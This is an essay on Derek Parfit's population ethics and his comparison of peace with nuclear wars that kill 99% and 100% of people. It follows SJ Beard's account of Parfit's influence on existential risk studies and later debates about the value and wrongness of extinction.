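# SJ Beard on Derek Parfit's influence on existential risk thinking

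## Derek Parfit, SJ Beard and the comparison of possible futures

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher who asked how bad it would be for humanity to end. SJ Beard is a philosopher who studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Beard met Parfit late in Parfit's life, wrote a doctoral thesis on problems Parfit had made famous, and has since argued that Parfit's work helped to inspire research on existential risk. Beard and a colleague, Patrick Kaczmarek, have also tried to work out where Parfit's last ideas were heading. Much of this work goes back to a few arguments that Parfit published in 1984.

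Parfit read history at Oxford and turned to philosophy only in 1966, during a fellowship in the United States. A year later he was elected to All Souls College, Oxford, where fellows have no teaching duties, and he never left. He found it very hard to finish anything. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, recounts that the college was still waiting for three books Parfit had promised when it extended his fellowship to 1984 and warned him that he would lose it if no substantial book had appeared by then. He met the deadline with *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which deals in turn with self-defeating moral theories, rationality over time, personal identity and future generations. The last part belongs to population ethics, and McMahan, in *Derek Parfit as I Knew Him*, calls Parfit, his former supervisor, the "progenitor" of that field. Two volumes of *On What Matters*,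 a defence of objective moral truth, followed in 2011. A third came out in 2017, a few weeks after Parfit's death on 2 January.

Beard studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, worked as a freelance researcher around the House of Lords, and took a master's degree and a doctorate at the London School of Economics. Beard's doctoral thesis, *Persons and value* (Beard, 2015), argued that a satisfactory theory of population ethics is possible, despite several results that seem to rule one out. It did so by giving the best and worst episodes of a life a value beyond what they add to that person's welfare. According to the profile of Beard published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Beard then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on a project called "Population Ethics: theory and practice", before moving to CSER. More recently, Foresight Institute's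 *SJ Beard* describes them as a research affiliate at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and lists a 2025 book, *Existential Hope*.

Beard has self-published a short biography of Parfit, which CSER introduces by describing him as someone "with whom they had previously worked", without further detail. Beard gave a fuller account in a 2020 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*. Beard travelled to Stockholm for the ceremony at which Parfit received the Rolf Schock Prize, a major award in philosophy, told him that *Reasons and Persons* had changed their life, and asked to talk over some ideas. Parfit said no. Beard came to believe that he was not being rude, but knew he was in bad health and had allotted his time. Beard sent him the thesis anyway and kept him informed of revisions. Shortly before Beard was due to submit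 it, Parfit got in touch, called it brilliant and invited Beard to Oxford, where they had a long conversation.

This is one person's recollection from about five years later, and the podcast's write-up is inaccurate in places (it puts the doctorate at Oxford, which the LSE's record of the thesis contradicts). But the story fits what others report of Parfit. Dancy remembers him returning comments longer than the papers people had sent him, and McMahan once had a twelve-hour session with him in Princeton when Parfit was no longer officially his supervisor. The dates fit as well. Parfit won the prize in 2014, and the Institute for Futures Studies, in *Personal identity and population ethics* (2015), still listed Beard as a doctoral candidate for a talk on 18 May 2015. So the evidence supports correspondence and a discussion of the thesis within the last three years of Parfit's life, but not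 a closer relationship. Parfit was not one of the three LSE philosophers who supervised the thesis, and he and Beard have no known joint publication. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek base their account of what Parfit believed at the end of his life on his published papers and unpublished drafts.

### Which people will exist, and how many

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most moral questions don't require such comparisons. Suppose somebody leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. Parfit sees no reason to discount the injury because it happens later, just as nobody would excuse an archer because the stranger his arrow wounded was far away. The same child will walk through the wood whether or not the glass is there, but many larger decisions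 change who is born.

Who is born depends on when conception happens. If your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed, and any child they conceived later would have been someone else. A major economic policy changes whom people marry and when they have children, and the effect spreads with each generation. Parfit thinks it plausible that after three centuries, nobody in the community would have been born under the other policy. He asks his readers how many of them would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

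Parfit's main example is a case he calls Depletion, in which a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, the quality of life is slightly higher for three centuries and then, for many centuries, much lower than it would have been under conservation, though people's lives are still worth living. The people alive four hundred years later would not have existed if the community had conserved, because other people would have been born instead. This makes it harder to sustain the natural complaint that the community has harmed its descendants. The Non-Identity Problem is the difficulty of saying why a choice is bad when the people with worse lives would not have existed otherwise.

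On a person-affecting view, what is good or bad must be good or bad for someone. The simplest version implies that there is nothing wrong with Depletion, because the choice is worse for no one who ever lives. Parfit considered this very implausible and concluded in 1984 that the view should be rejected. He also held that the objection to Depletion is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to live either way.

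To defend this, he imagined two medical programmes, with money for only one. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise leave their children with a disability. The second would test women who intend to conceive, and advise those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Each programme would mean that 1,000 children a year are born without the disability. Cancelling the pregnancy programme would leave disabled people whom it could have cured, but cancelling the other would make nobody worse off, because the parents who waited would have had different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, though he admitted that some people he knew disagreed. Anyone who thinks the pregnancy programme has even a slightly stronger claim is giving weight to whether an outcome is worse for particular people. In a paper published after his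 death, Parfit became more sympathetic to one family of person-affecting views.

Things get harder when the number of people varies too, because one must then decide whether additional lives can make up for worse ones. The total view holds that they can. It ranks an outcome as better the greater its sum of wellbeing, however many people share it. Parfit starts with a population A and a population B that is twice as large, where each life in B is worse than a life in A but more than half as good. B then has the larger sum, much as two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle. The same arithmetic favours a still larger and still worse-off population over B, and it does not stop until it reaches Z, an enormous population whose members have lives only just worth living. In illustrative figures, with zero as the level at which a life stops being worth living:

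| Population | Number of people | Wellbeing of each | Sum of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion |

On the total view, Z is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It states that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ten billion is the only figure here that comes from Parfit, who doubted that anyone could measure the quality of lives so exactly. He asks the reader to picture the lives in Z as uniformly drab, with very little happiness in each.

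One could reply that no one will ever have to choose between A and Z. Parfit agreed, but he thought that only a shortage of resources made the choice impossible, which is no reason to ignore what a principle implies. He contrasted Z with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from whatever it consumes that maximizing total happiness requires sacrificing everyone else to it. Nozick's example is open to the fair objection that nobody can imagine a life a million times better than the best human life. Z avoids this objection because anyone can imagine a life barely worth living, and then very many such lives.

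Ranking outcomes by average wellbeing does not help much. Hear This Idea describes a world with a single inhabitant in unbearable agony. Adding a billion people in very slightly milder agony would raise the average.

One can also reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. The first step adds another 10 billion people at level 80 to the 10 billion at level 100, leaving the original group unaffected. Since the newcomers' lives are well worth living, it is hard to see how their existence makes things worse. The second step brings everybody to level 95. The original group loses 5 each and the newcomers gain 15 each, so total wellbeing and equality both increase, which looks like an improvement. The result is 20 billion people at level 95, apparently better than 10 billion at level 100. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to a vast population with wellbeing barely above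 zero. To block the argument, one has to deny that adding good lives is harmless, that the levelling is an improvement, or that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

Each denial has drawbacks. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that, for various lists of attractive conditions, a series of theorems shows that no theory can satisfy every condition on the list, so choosing a theory seems to mean deciding which intuition to give up. Parfit still hoped that an acceptable theory existed. He called it Theory X and said in 1984 that he had not found it.

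### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Human extinction is the most extreme possible change in population. When Parfit turns to the question of how many people there should ever be, he remarks that the answer may affect our view about nuclear weapons. He returns to these weapons on the last two pages of the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, where he compares peace with two possible nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the people alive and one that kills everyone. The first war is worse than peace, and the second is worse still. Parfit asks which of these two differences is greater. He believes most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

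Parfit's verdict depends on what could happen after the war. It looks perverse if we count only deaths. If the world had five billion people, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 4.95 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill only 50 million more.

The argument depends first on those 50 million survivors being able to recover. Parfit leaves this assumption unstated, but Hear This Idea includes it when retelling the argument, supposing that the remaining 1% eventually rebuild civilisation to something like its earlier level. If the survivors never rebuilt, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost its potential without dying out at once, and the gap between the two wars would shrink. Parfit offers no evidence about how likely recovery would be.

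Parfit's stated premises are about time. He writes that the Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history. Parfit compares that whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since 10,000 years out of a billion correspond to about 0.9 seconds out of 24 hours. The 100% war removes all the rest of this history, which the 99% war only interrupts near its start.

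A long future is not necessarily a valuable one, so Parfit appeals to two groups of people who would agree with him for very different reasons. Classical utilitarians would say, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick did, that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes, because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Hear This Idea credits that judgement to Parfit, but in the book he is reporting what utilitarians would claim. Their reasoning requires that future lives contain more happiness than misery. If most of those lives were not worth living, the same reasoning would favour extinction. The podcast's write-up acknowledges this, but notes that life satisfaction has risen and child mortality has fallen over the past century. That is encouraging, but a century is a short record compared with a billion years. The utilitarian case also adds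 up wellbeing across lives in the same way that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so a reader who finds Z repugnant has some reason to be wary of it.

The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. On this view, extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Parfit expected the greatest progress in non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. This view avoids the trouble with Z, since a huge population of drab lives need not contain any great science or art. But it depends on the prediction that later centuries will surpass earlier ones, and Parfit doesn't give enough grounds for his confidence about the arts and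 sciences. He is more careful about ethics, saying only that it is not irrational to have high hopes.

Neither group explains for whom the loss of the future would be bad. The people who would have lived in it are never born, so the Non-Identity Problem applies on the largest possible scale. Someone who holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone could accept all of Parfit's facts about the Earth and the age of civilisation, and still think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

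## How Parfit's argument reached the field and what Beard criticises there

Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars fills two pages of a long book that is mostly about other things. Beard's explanation of how it came to matter outside philosophy departments starts with Parfit himself. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Beard says that Parfit began doing philosophy in 1968, the year of the Paris uprisings and the Prague Spring, when people were thinking about changing the world, and that he wanted his philosophy to do so. (Parfit actually began about two years earlier.) Beard also thinks Parfit believed that people are reckless about the future partly because they doubt that there are objective moral facts. If so, the long defence of moral truth in *On What Matters* also had a practical aim. But Beard says Parfit "wasn't very practically minded" and trusted other people to come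 along and use his arguments.

The podcast's hosts call these people "Parfit's children" and count Beard among them, along with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves. Beard points out that many of them no longer have normal philosophy jobs and instead work on existential risk or in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it.

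Beard takes the same view in their biography of Parfit. Parfit had hoped to write a fourth volume of *On What Matters*, which would present his theories about future generations and apply moral philosophy to real-world problems. Beard writes that Parfit never completed it, but that this "does not seem to matter so much", because he had inspired others to work in effective altruism and given them sound arguments. The Effective Altruism Forum's article on Parfit reproduces this passage. In its summary of the biography, CSER also counts the founders of the existential risk community among the researchers Parfit inspired.

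Parfit's own words support the part about effective altruism better than the part about extinction. In October 2015 he spoke at the Oxford Union for an event organised by Giving What We Can, a group Ord had co-founded to encourage donations to effective charities. He praised the student groups trying to relieve suffering and early death among the world's two billion poorest people, and called this the greatest moral problem rich people are likely to face. But he did name existential risk, alongside global poverty, as a subject for the volume he never wrote.

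Parfit has a much smaller part in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020 that Beard wrote with Émile P. Torres, another scholar of existential risk. They date the field, Existential Risk Studies, from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They place novelists, worried nuclear scientists and the philosopher John Leslie before him. They credit Sidgwick with the utilitarian argument against extinction, and note that he was thinking of universal celibacy, not of weapons. They mention Parfit only once in the main text, saying that he and Peter Singer inspired Ord to give away much of his income. Effective altruists at first concentrated on global poverty.

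Beard and Torres mention Parfit's two wars in an endnote, as a forerunner of Bostrom's rule that one should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. In the same note they quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in a 1983 article about nuclear winter that anyone measuring extinction in numbers should include the people who would never be born. Sagan put the figure at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years. A version of Parfit's argument was therefore in print a year before *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit and Sagan considered only extinction, while Bostrom's definition also covers other existential risks. Beard told Hear This Idea that Bostrom set out to create the field after his doctorate and "established the hell out of it".

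So calling Parfit a founder would overstate his role. His influence is easier to see after 2009, as effective altruism grew. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis set out longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. In an essay that year, Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage argued that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, not the billions of painful deaths. This is very close to Parfit's point, and although the resemblance doesn't prove influence, other writers also make the connection. According to the Forum's article, Parfit's argument motivated many effective altruists to work on extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, disputes their conclusions but also attributes them to "followers of Parfit".

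Parfit's work led Beard to the field by a more ordinary route. Beard chose future generations as a thesis topic because they loved *Reasons and Persons*, and then saw that the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, wanted a researcher in population ethics. This surprised Beard, because people regarded the subject as a dead end for new PhDs. Beard said, "I really stumbled in to the existential risk community".

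### Values that few people share

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves and place themselves in the third. The first formed around Bostrom and combined the total view with transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. On the total view, every good life adds value, so a great deal depends on how many there could be. Bostrom estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people per century, or 10³⁸ if the people were computer simulations. The second wave came with effective altruism. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but they kept the aim of creating as much value as possible, which they usually understood in utilitarian terms.

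Beard and Torres object that few people hold the first wave's values. If the aim is to subjugate nature and create some 10⁴⁶ future people, they write, most academics and members of the public are likely to conclude that the field is absurd. They add that this doesn't necessarily make the field's claims false. But these values did harm the field in practice, since researchers concentrated on a few risks from new technology and had fewer chances to work with people who did not share their goals.

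Beard and Torres make a similar criticism of the second wave's impersonalism, the view that the amount of good matters but not whom it is good for. They say that most philosophers reject this view, and that critics think we should care about people who exist now instead of people who may never exist. Some effective altruists calculate that a minute reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving huge numbers of people now alive, but that result could equally be a reason to reject the premises. Beard and Torres also suspect that some researchers withheld criticism for fear that funding would go elsewhere, though they admit that such claims are hard to verify.

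None of this criticism is aimed at Parfit by name, and only some of it applies to him. He thought the total view led to a repugnant conclusion and spent decades looking for a better one. The second half of his case against extinction concerned the sciences, the arts and justice, which Bostrom's estimates leave out. Some longtermists come close to it when they talk of maximising whatever one values, from poetry to sport. The charge of impersonalism fits Parfit's views in 1984 much better, when he argued that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody.

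Researchers in the third wave mostly study how connected systems, such as food supply, trade and government, could fail together, and they have no agreed ethical theory. Beard's work on climate change belongs to this wave. Beard thinks a general breakdown of organised societies is more likely than one cataclysmic event. Beard and Torres trace the shift in values partly to Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, who holds that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to living people, not because of the value lost afterwards. If she is right, a disaster that kills everyone is not vastly worse than one that kills nearly everyone. Some people in the third wave reject Parfit's verdict to the contrary, which is on the last two pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Beard's favourite book.

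A defender of the field could answer that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on utilitarian values. Beard and Torres themselves say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing extinction, and even allowing it, though most give this less weight than utilitarians do. The hosts of Hear This Idea give some reasons: extinction would cut short billions of present lives, probably in pain, and it would betray earlier generations, who worked trusting that later ones would benefit. These reasons are a good answer to anyone who thinks only utilitarians should worry about extinction, but they don't restore Parfit's ranking, because the pain and early deaths would be nearly as great in the war that kills 99%. The debt to earlier generations does distinguish that war from one that kills everyone, but it's not obvious that it makes the difference between the two wars greater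 than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%.

Beard's 2025 book, *Existential Hope*, shares its title with a term from the second wave. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt used it in 2015 for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future, such as settling other planets. Beard's own hope, as described in their Foresight Institute profile, is more modest. They hope for "safe, joyous, and inclusive futures for human beings on planet earth". Foresight Institute's podcast with Beard, *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, covers why it might be dangerous to aim for a "happy ever after" and why it may be safer for each generation to make its own improvements. The hosts introduce the same conversation, under the title *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, by suggesting that we might not need an abstract philosophical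 theory to guide us. That suggestion is the hosts' rather than Beard's, but it fits the third wave and is very different from Parfit's search for Theory X.

### From Parfit's comparison to a priority

Parfit compared two wars on the assumption that they happen. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing them needs numbers, which Beard found were missing. Theories of population ethics take as inputs how many people there will be, how well off they are and what risks they face, and Beard told Hear This Idea that "nobody else is providing these numbers". With colleagues, Beard reviewed attempts to quantify the risk of a global catastrophe and found that researchers were neglecting many available methods. Engineers, for example, use fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Nobody had tried this for catastrophic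 climate change or a global pandemic.

Beard also doubts that the overall figures matter much. They say that it rarely affects a decision whether the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 or 2 in 2,000, and that the useful question is how much we can reduce it. The philosopher Thorstad has shown that the total level of existential risk can matter a great deal, and in the opposite direction from what most people would expect.

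Thorstad starts with a model, due to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Extinction is the only existential catastrophe in the model, and our actions affect only this century's risk. Suppose r is 20%, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 and to the median estimate of 19% at a 2008 conference in Oxford. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value and, on average, four more centuries' worth, so survival is worth 5v. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which is worth a fifth of 5v, or v. If r is 2%, survival is worth 50v, but removing the risk raises the chance of survival by only two percentage points, which is also worth v. In this model, eliminating this century's risk is worth v whatever the level of risk.

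Future centuries may be better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad also lets their value grow. The next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on, while the other assumptions stay the same. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r, which can't exceed v/r. At a risk of 20%, the limit is five times the value of the present century, which Thorstad calls "nothing to sneeze at, but not yet astronomical" in a blog post about the paper. At 0.2%, it is five hundred times that value. So people who publish alarming estimates may be weakening their own case for spending money on preventing extinction instead of, say, reducing poverty. Faster growth raises the figures, but it also means that a high estimate of risk lowers them by a larger factor. Lasting precautions help less than one would hope. If the value of a century is constant and the risk is 20%, cutting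 the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

This weakens Parfit's premise about time, though it does not refute his claim about the two wars. The Earth may remain habitable for a billion years, but at a risk of 20% per century humanity can expect about four more centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years would leave only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting the full billion years.

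Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the danger will pass. Sagan thought that a civilisation with powerful new technology goes through a "time of perils", and if humanity survives it, the risk may become very low. The table shows the value, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends and every century has the same value.

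| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. Thorstad thinks the reasons to expect this are weak. Humanity might become wiser, for instance by uniting, but this would make extinction at most seven times as important to China and India, since each already contains over 15% of the world's people. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but each country would rather leave that to the others. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence could end the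 dangerous period.

But one can be unsure about the safe period and still give it weight. A critic of Thorstad, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Someone who gives a one-in-ten chance to the most favourable case in the table should value the cut in risk at 16v or more from that case alone. To reject this conclusion, one has to be fairly confident that the safe period won't come, and showing that the arguments for it are weak isn't enough. But one in ten is only a guess, and a guess of one in ten thousand would make the benefit negligible. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model with more complicated patterns of risk and with effects that persist for different lengths of time, to find out when reducing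 existential risk should be a global priority.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenge another premise, Parfit's assumption that humanity would recover from a disaster that left survivors. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), they accept that future lives count equally and that there could be very many of them. But in standard economic models, they point out, economic conditions affect how many children people have through wages and wealth per person, not through the size of the population. If a war killed half the people and destroyed half of the buildings, machines and other capital, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Wages would stay the same, people would have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population would permanently remain half of what it would have been without the war.

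If we apply this to Parfit's wars and assume that destruction is proportional to deaths, the war that kills 99% of people also eliminates 99% of future lives. The war that kills everyone eliminates only the remaining 1%, so Parfit's ranking is the wrong way round. Extending models of working economies to fifty million survivors in the ruins is a bold step, but Parfit gave no evidence for recovery either. His premise does hold in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, because survivors have more resources each and their numbers recover. But in that model, permanently expanding the supply of resources would also permanently raise the population, so that would become the rival to preventing extinction.

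To compare priorities, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments have already divided their money among risks so as to save the most present lives. A donor who cares about the long run should then look at the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a disaster, divided by the share of present lives that would be lost. This ratio is 1 both for extinction and for the war that destroys half the people and half the capital, so the donor's next dollar does as much good against either.

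Preventing extinction is then one good use of money among several, and the comparison depends heavily on the assumption about governments. Governments may well neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, since no country has experienced it and each can leave it to others. If so, the next dollar would achieve more when spent on preventing extinction. Parfit's text also provides a reply to Alexandrie and Eden, who count lives, because only the utilitarian half of his case depends on how many lives there are. If they managed to rebuild, fifty million survivors could still do physics and write novels, though more slowly than five billion people. Someone who cares most about the sciences, the arts and justice can therefore still think that losing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than losing the other 99%.

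## Whether the loss of future people makes extinction wrong

Someone with a person-affecting view can object that Parfit's case against extinction doesn't identify anyone for whom the loss of the future would be bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the underlying thought by saying that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people", a slogan quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

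Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, isolates the problem by imagining an extinction in which nobody dies early. People discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. If outcomes can be worse, and acts can be wrong, only when they are worse for someone, then nothing bad has happened and nobody has acted wrongly. Parfit called these two principles "narrow" and thought them deeply mistaken, though not obviously so.

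### Parfit's change of mind

In 1984 Parfit responded by giving up person-affecting views. He proposed that if two outcomes would have the same number of people, the worse one is the one whose people have the lower quality of life, whoever they are. He also considered a wider person-affecting principle, but rejected it because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2011 he still held that people who never exist have no personal reasons we can appeal to, so we must appeal to the impartial reasons of people who do exist. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle*, notes that Parfit returned to the wider principle more than thirty years after first discussing it.

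By then Parfit regarded his appeal to impersonal principles as "a bad mistake". He submitted the new paper to a journal on 1 January 2017, the day before he died. The paper had no conclusion and ended with the word "unfinished". McMahan prepared it for publication.

The paper relies on existential benefit, a term Parfit took from McMahan for the good a person receives by coming to exist with a life that is good for them. The usual objection is that something benefits you only if the alternative would have been worse for you. Never existing would not have been worse for you, because there would have been no you, so existence can't have benefited you. Parfit denied that benefits have to be comparative. Some things, such as a sports team, are good only in relation to others, but friendship is good in itself. A life can be good in the same way for the person living it, even though never existing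 would not have been worse for them.

Parfit thought this was clearer for suffering. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would be worse if Sam existed, but saying that non-existence would have been better *for Sam* suggests that there would have been a Sam to enjoy it. Parfit preferred to say that the life would be bad for Sam and that non-existence would not be. Anyone who accepts this about miserable lives needs a reason to reject the parallel claim about happy ones.

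Parfit then stated the Wide Principle, that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not the same people benefit in both. In one of his cases, Jack will exist whatever happens, but only one of Jane and Sally will. He counts each year of life as an equal benefit.

| Outcome | Jack | Jane | Sally | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lives to 70 | Lives to 80 | Never exists | 150 |
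| B | Lives to 71 | Never exists | Lives to 60 | 131 |

Jack's extra year in B is a comparative benefit, because he exists in both outcomes and would otherwise die at 70. Jane's eighty years and Sally's sixty are existential benefits. On a narrow principle, only what is better or worse for people who exist in both outcomes counts, so B is better because Jack gains a year. On the Wide Principle, A is better, because Jane would gain twenty more years from existing than Sally would, which is much more than Jack loses.

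The same reasoning applies to extinction. If humanity survives, a vast number of people may receive existential benefits that they would not receive if it died out. Parfit concluded that ending human history would probably make things go very much worse, and that it would be wrong to increase or ignore existential risks. This looks a lot like the total view in different words, so he added that it also matters how much each person benefits.

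### Whether existential benefits count for less

Many people think that benefits to those who will exist anyway should count for more. Parfit rejected this as a view about which outcomes are better, because it ranks outcomes in a circle. The next table shows the ages to which three people live.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| Q | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
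| R | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom lives twenty years longer in Q than in P, but Harry exists instead of Dick and gets twenty fewer years than Dick would have. If comparative benefits count even slightly more than the benefits of existing, Q is better than P. In the same way, R is better than Q because Harry gains twenty years, and P is better than R because Dick gains twenty. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others. Parfit thought that the goodness of outcomes can't work like this, and that all three are equally good.

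But Parfit allowed that we might give priority to actual people when deciding what to do. Suppose Jack is now 70 and about to die, and we can either give him another year or cause Jane to exist later instead of Sally. Parfit found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, even though this would not make things go best. He compared this to saving one's own children instead of a larger number of strangers. He also warned that if every generation favours people already alive, the generations may together "wreck the Earth".

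Beard and Kaczmarek are less careful about this distinction. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most* they say that wide principles don't necessarily make existential and comparative benefits equally valuable. That is true of the Wide Principle as worded, since it gives only one way an outcome can be worse and assigns no weights. But Parfit said that existential benefits do as much as comparative ones to make outcomes better. As a claim about outcomes, the unequal weighting is therefore Beard and Kaczmarek's view rather than Parfit's, though it is close to his view of what we owe to people.

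### Finneron-Burns and Frick

Even if extinction would make things go worse, causing it might not wrong the people who are never born. Parfit discussed this only briefly, in terms of what he called the No Complainants Claim, that an act can't be wrong unless there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. He said he would return to the claim but never did.

The claim fits well with the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' reasons can justify rejecting a principle, so one can't object merely that the universe would contain less value.

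Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this theory to four reasons for thinking extinction is wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would involve psychological traumas. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma.

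Her main argument concerns a principle that permits us not to create some person, X. To wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account. But if we follow the principle, X never exists and bears no burden, so we owe nobody a justification. She adds that existence is a condition for having interests, not itself an interest, so a person who is never created is not disadvantaged. In a footnote, she worries that if possible people could object to not being created, and their objections outweighed our burdens, every action or principle might be wrong.

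Johann Frick, another contractualist, defends the intuition that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. He thinks it fits the common view that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a good life is no reason to create them. He also points out that when governments decide how much saving lives on the roads is worth, they ignore the wellbeing of the survivors' descendants, and counting it would change the value of saving a life enormously. And if additional good lives have no value, the Repugnant Conclusion is easier to avoid.

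Neither Finneron-Burns nor Frick thinks that causing extinction would be all right. Finneron-Burns appeals to the harm to existing people. Frick says humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns replies that people die, so humanity is like a forest that survives only if someone plants new trees. Protecting humanity therefore requires creating some people, though not for their own benefit.

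### Beard and Kaczmarek's reply

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with these positive proposals. They dispute only the claim that contractualists must ignore the people who would never be born. Their argument has five premises:

1. We wrong someone if we fail to take their interests into account.
2. People have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens.
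3. Coming to exist with a good life benefits the person who lives it.
4. In judging a principle, we can consider the interests people have in the outcome where they exist, even if following the principle would mean that they never do.
5. Failing to benefit someone can give them grounds for reasonably rejecting a principle, even if they are not worse off as a result.

The people who would have had good lives can therefore supply reasons against a principle that permits causing extinction, and the loss of those lives is part of what makes causing extinction wrong.

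Finneron-Burns already accepts the definition of wronging, and Parfit defends the claim about existential benefits. The argument therefore rests mainly on the last premise, that failing to benefit someone can be grounds for a complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek defend it by noting that the distinction between failing to benefit people and burdening them hardly matters when the same people exist either way. If I withhold medicine from you, for example, I both fail to benefit you and leave you worse off. A choice can do the first without the second only when it affects who exists, and Beard and Kaczmarek see nothing in contractualism that makes burdens the only grounds for a complaint.

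That is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the matter as settled, but ordinary cases don't show that missed benefits matter on their own any more than they show that only burdens matter. Beard and Kaczmarek accept something like this in their conclusion, saying that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to change their mind. They call it legitimate to hold that possible people have no claims on us, but think this is only one of several positions open to a contractualist.

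Beard and Kaczmarek also overstate their case when they write that failing to create people with good lives would be "bad for these people" and a kind of harm. Parfit had denied this, saying that never existing could not even be bad for us. In their chapter on Theory X, they agree with him that the outcome is in no way bad for the person, and describe it as denying them a benefit. That is more consistent, but it gives the complaint less support.

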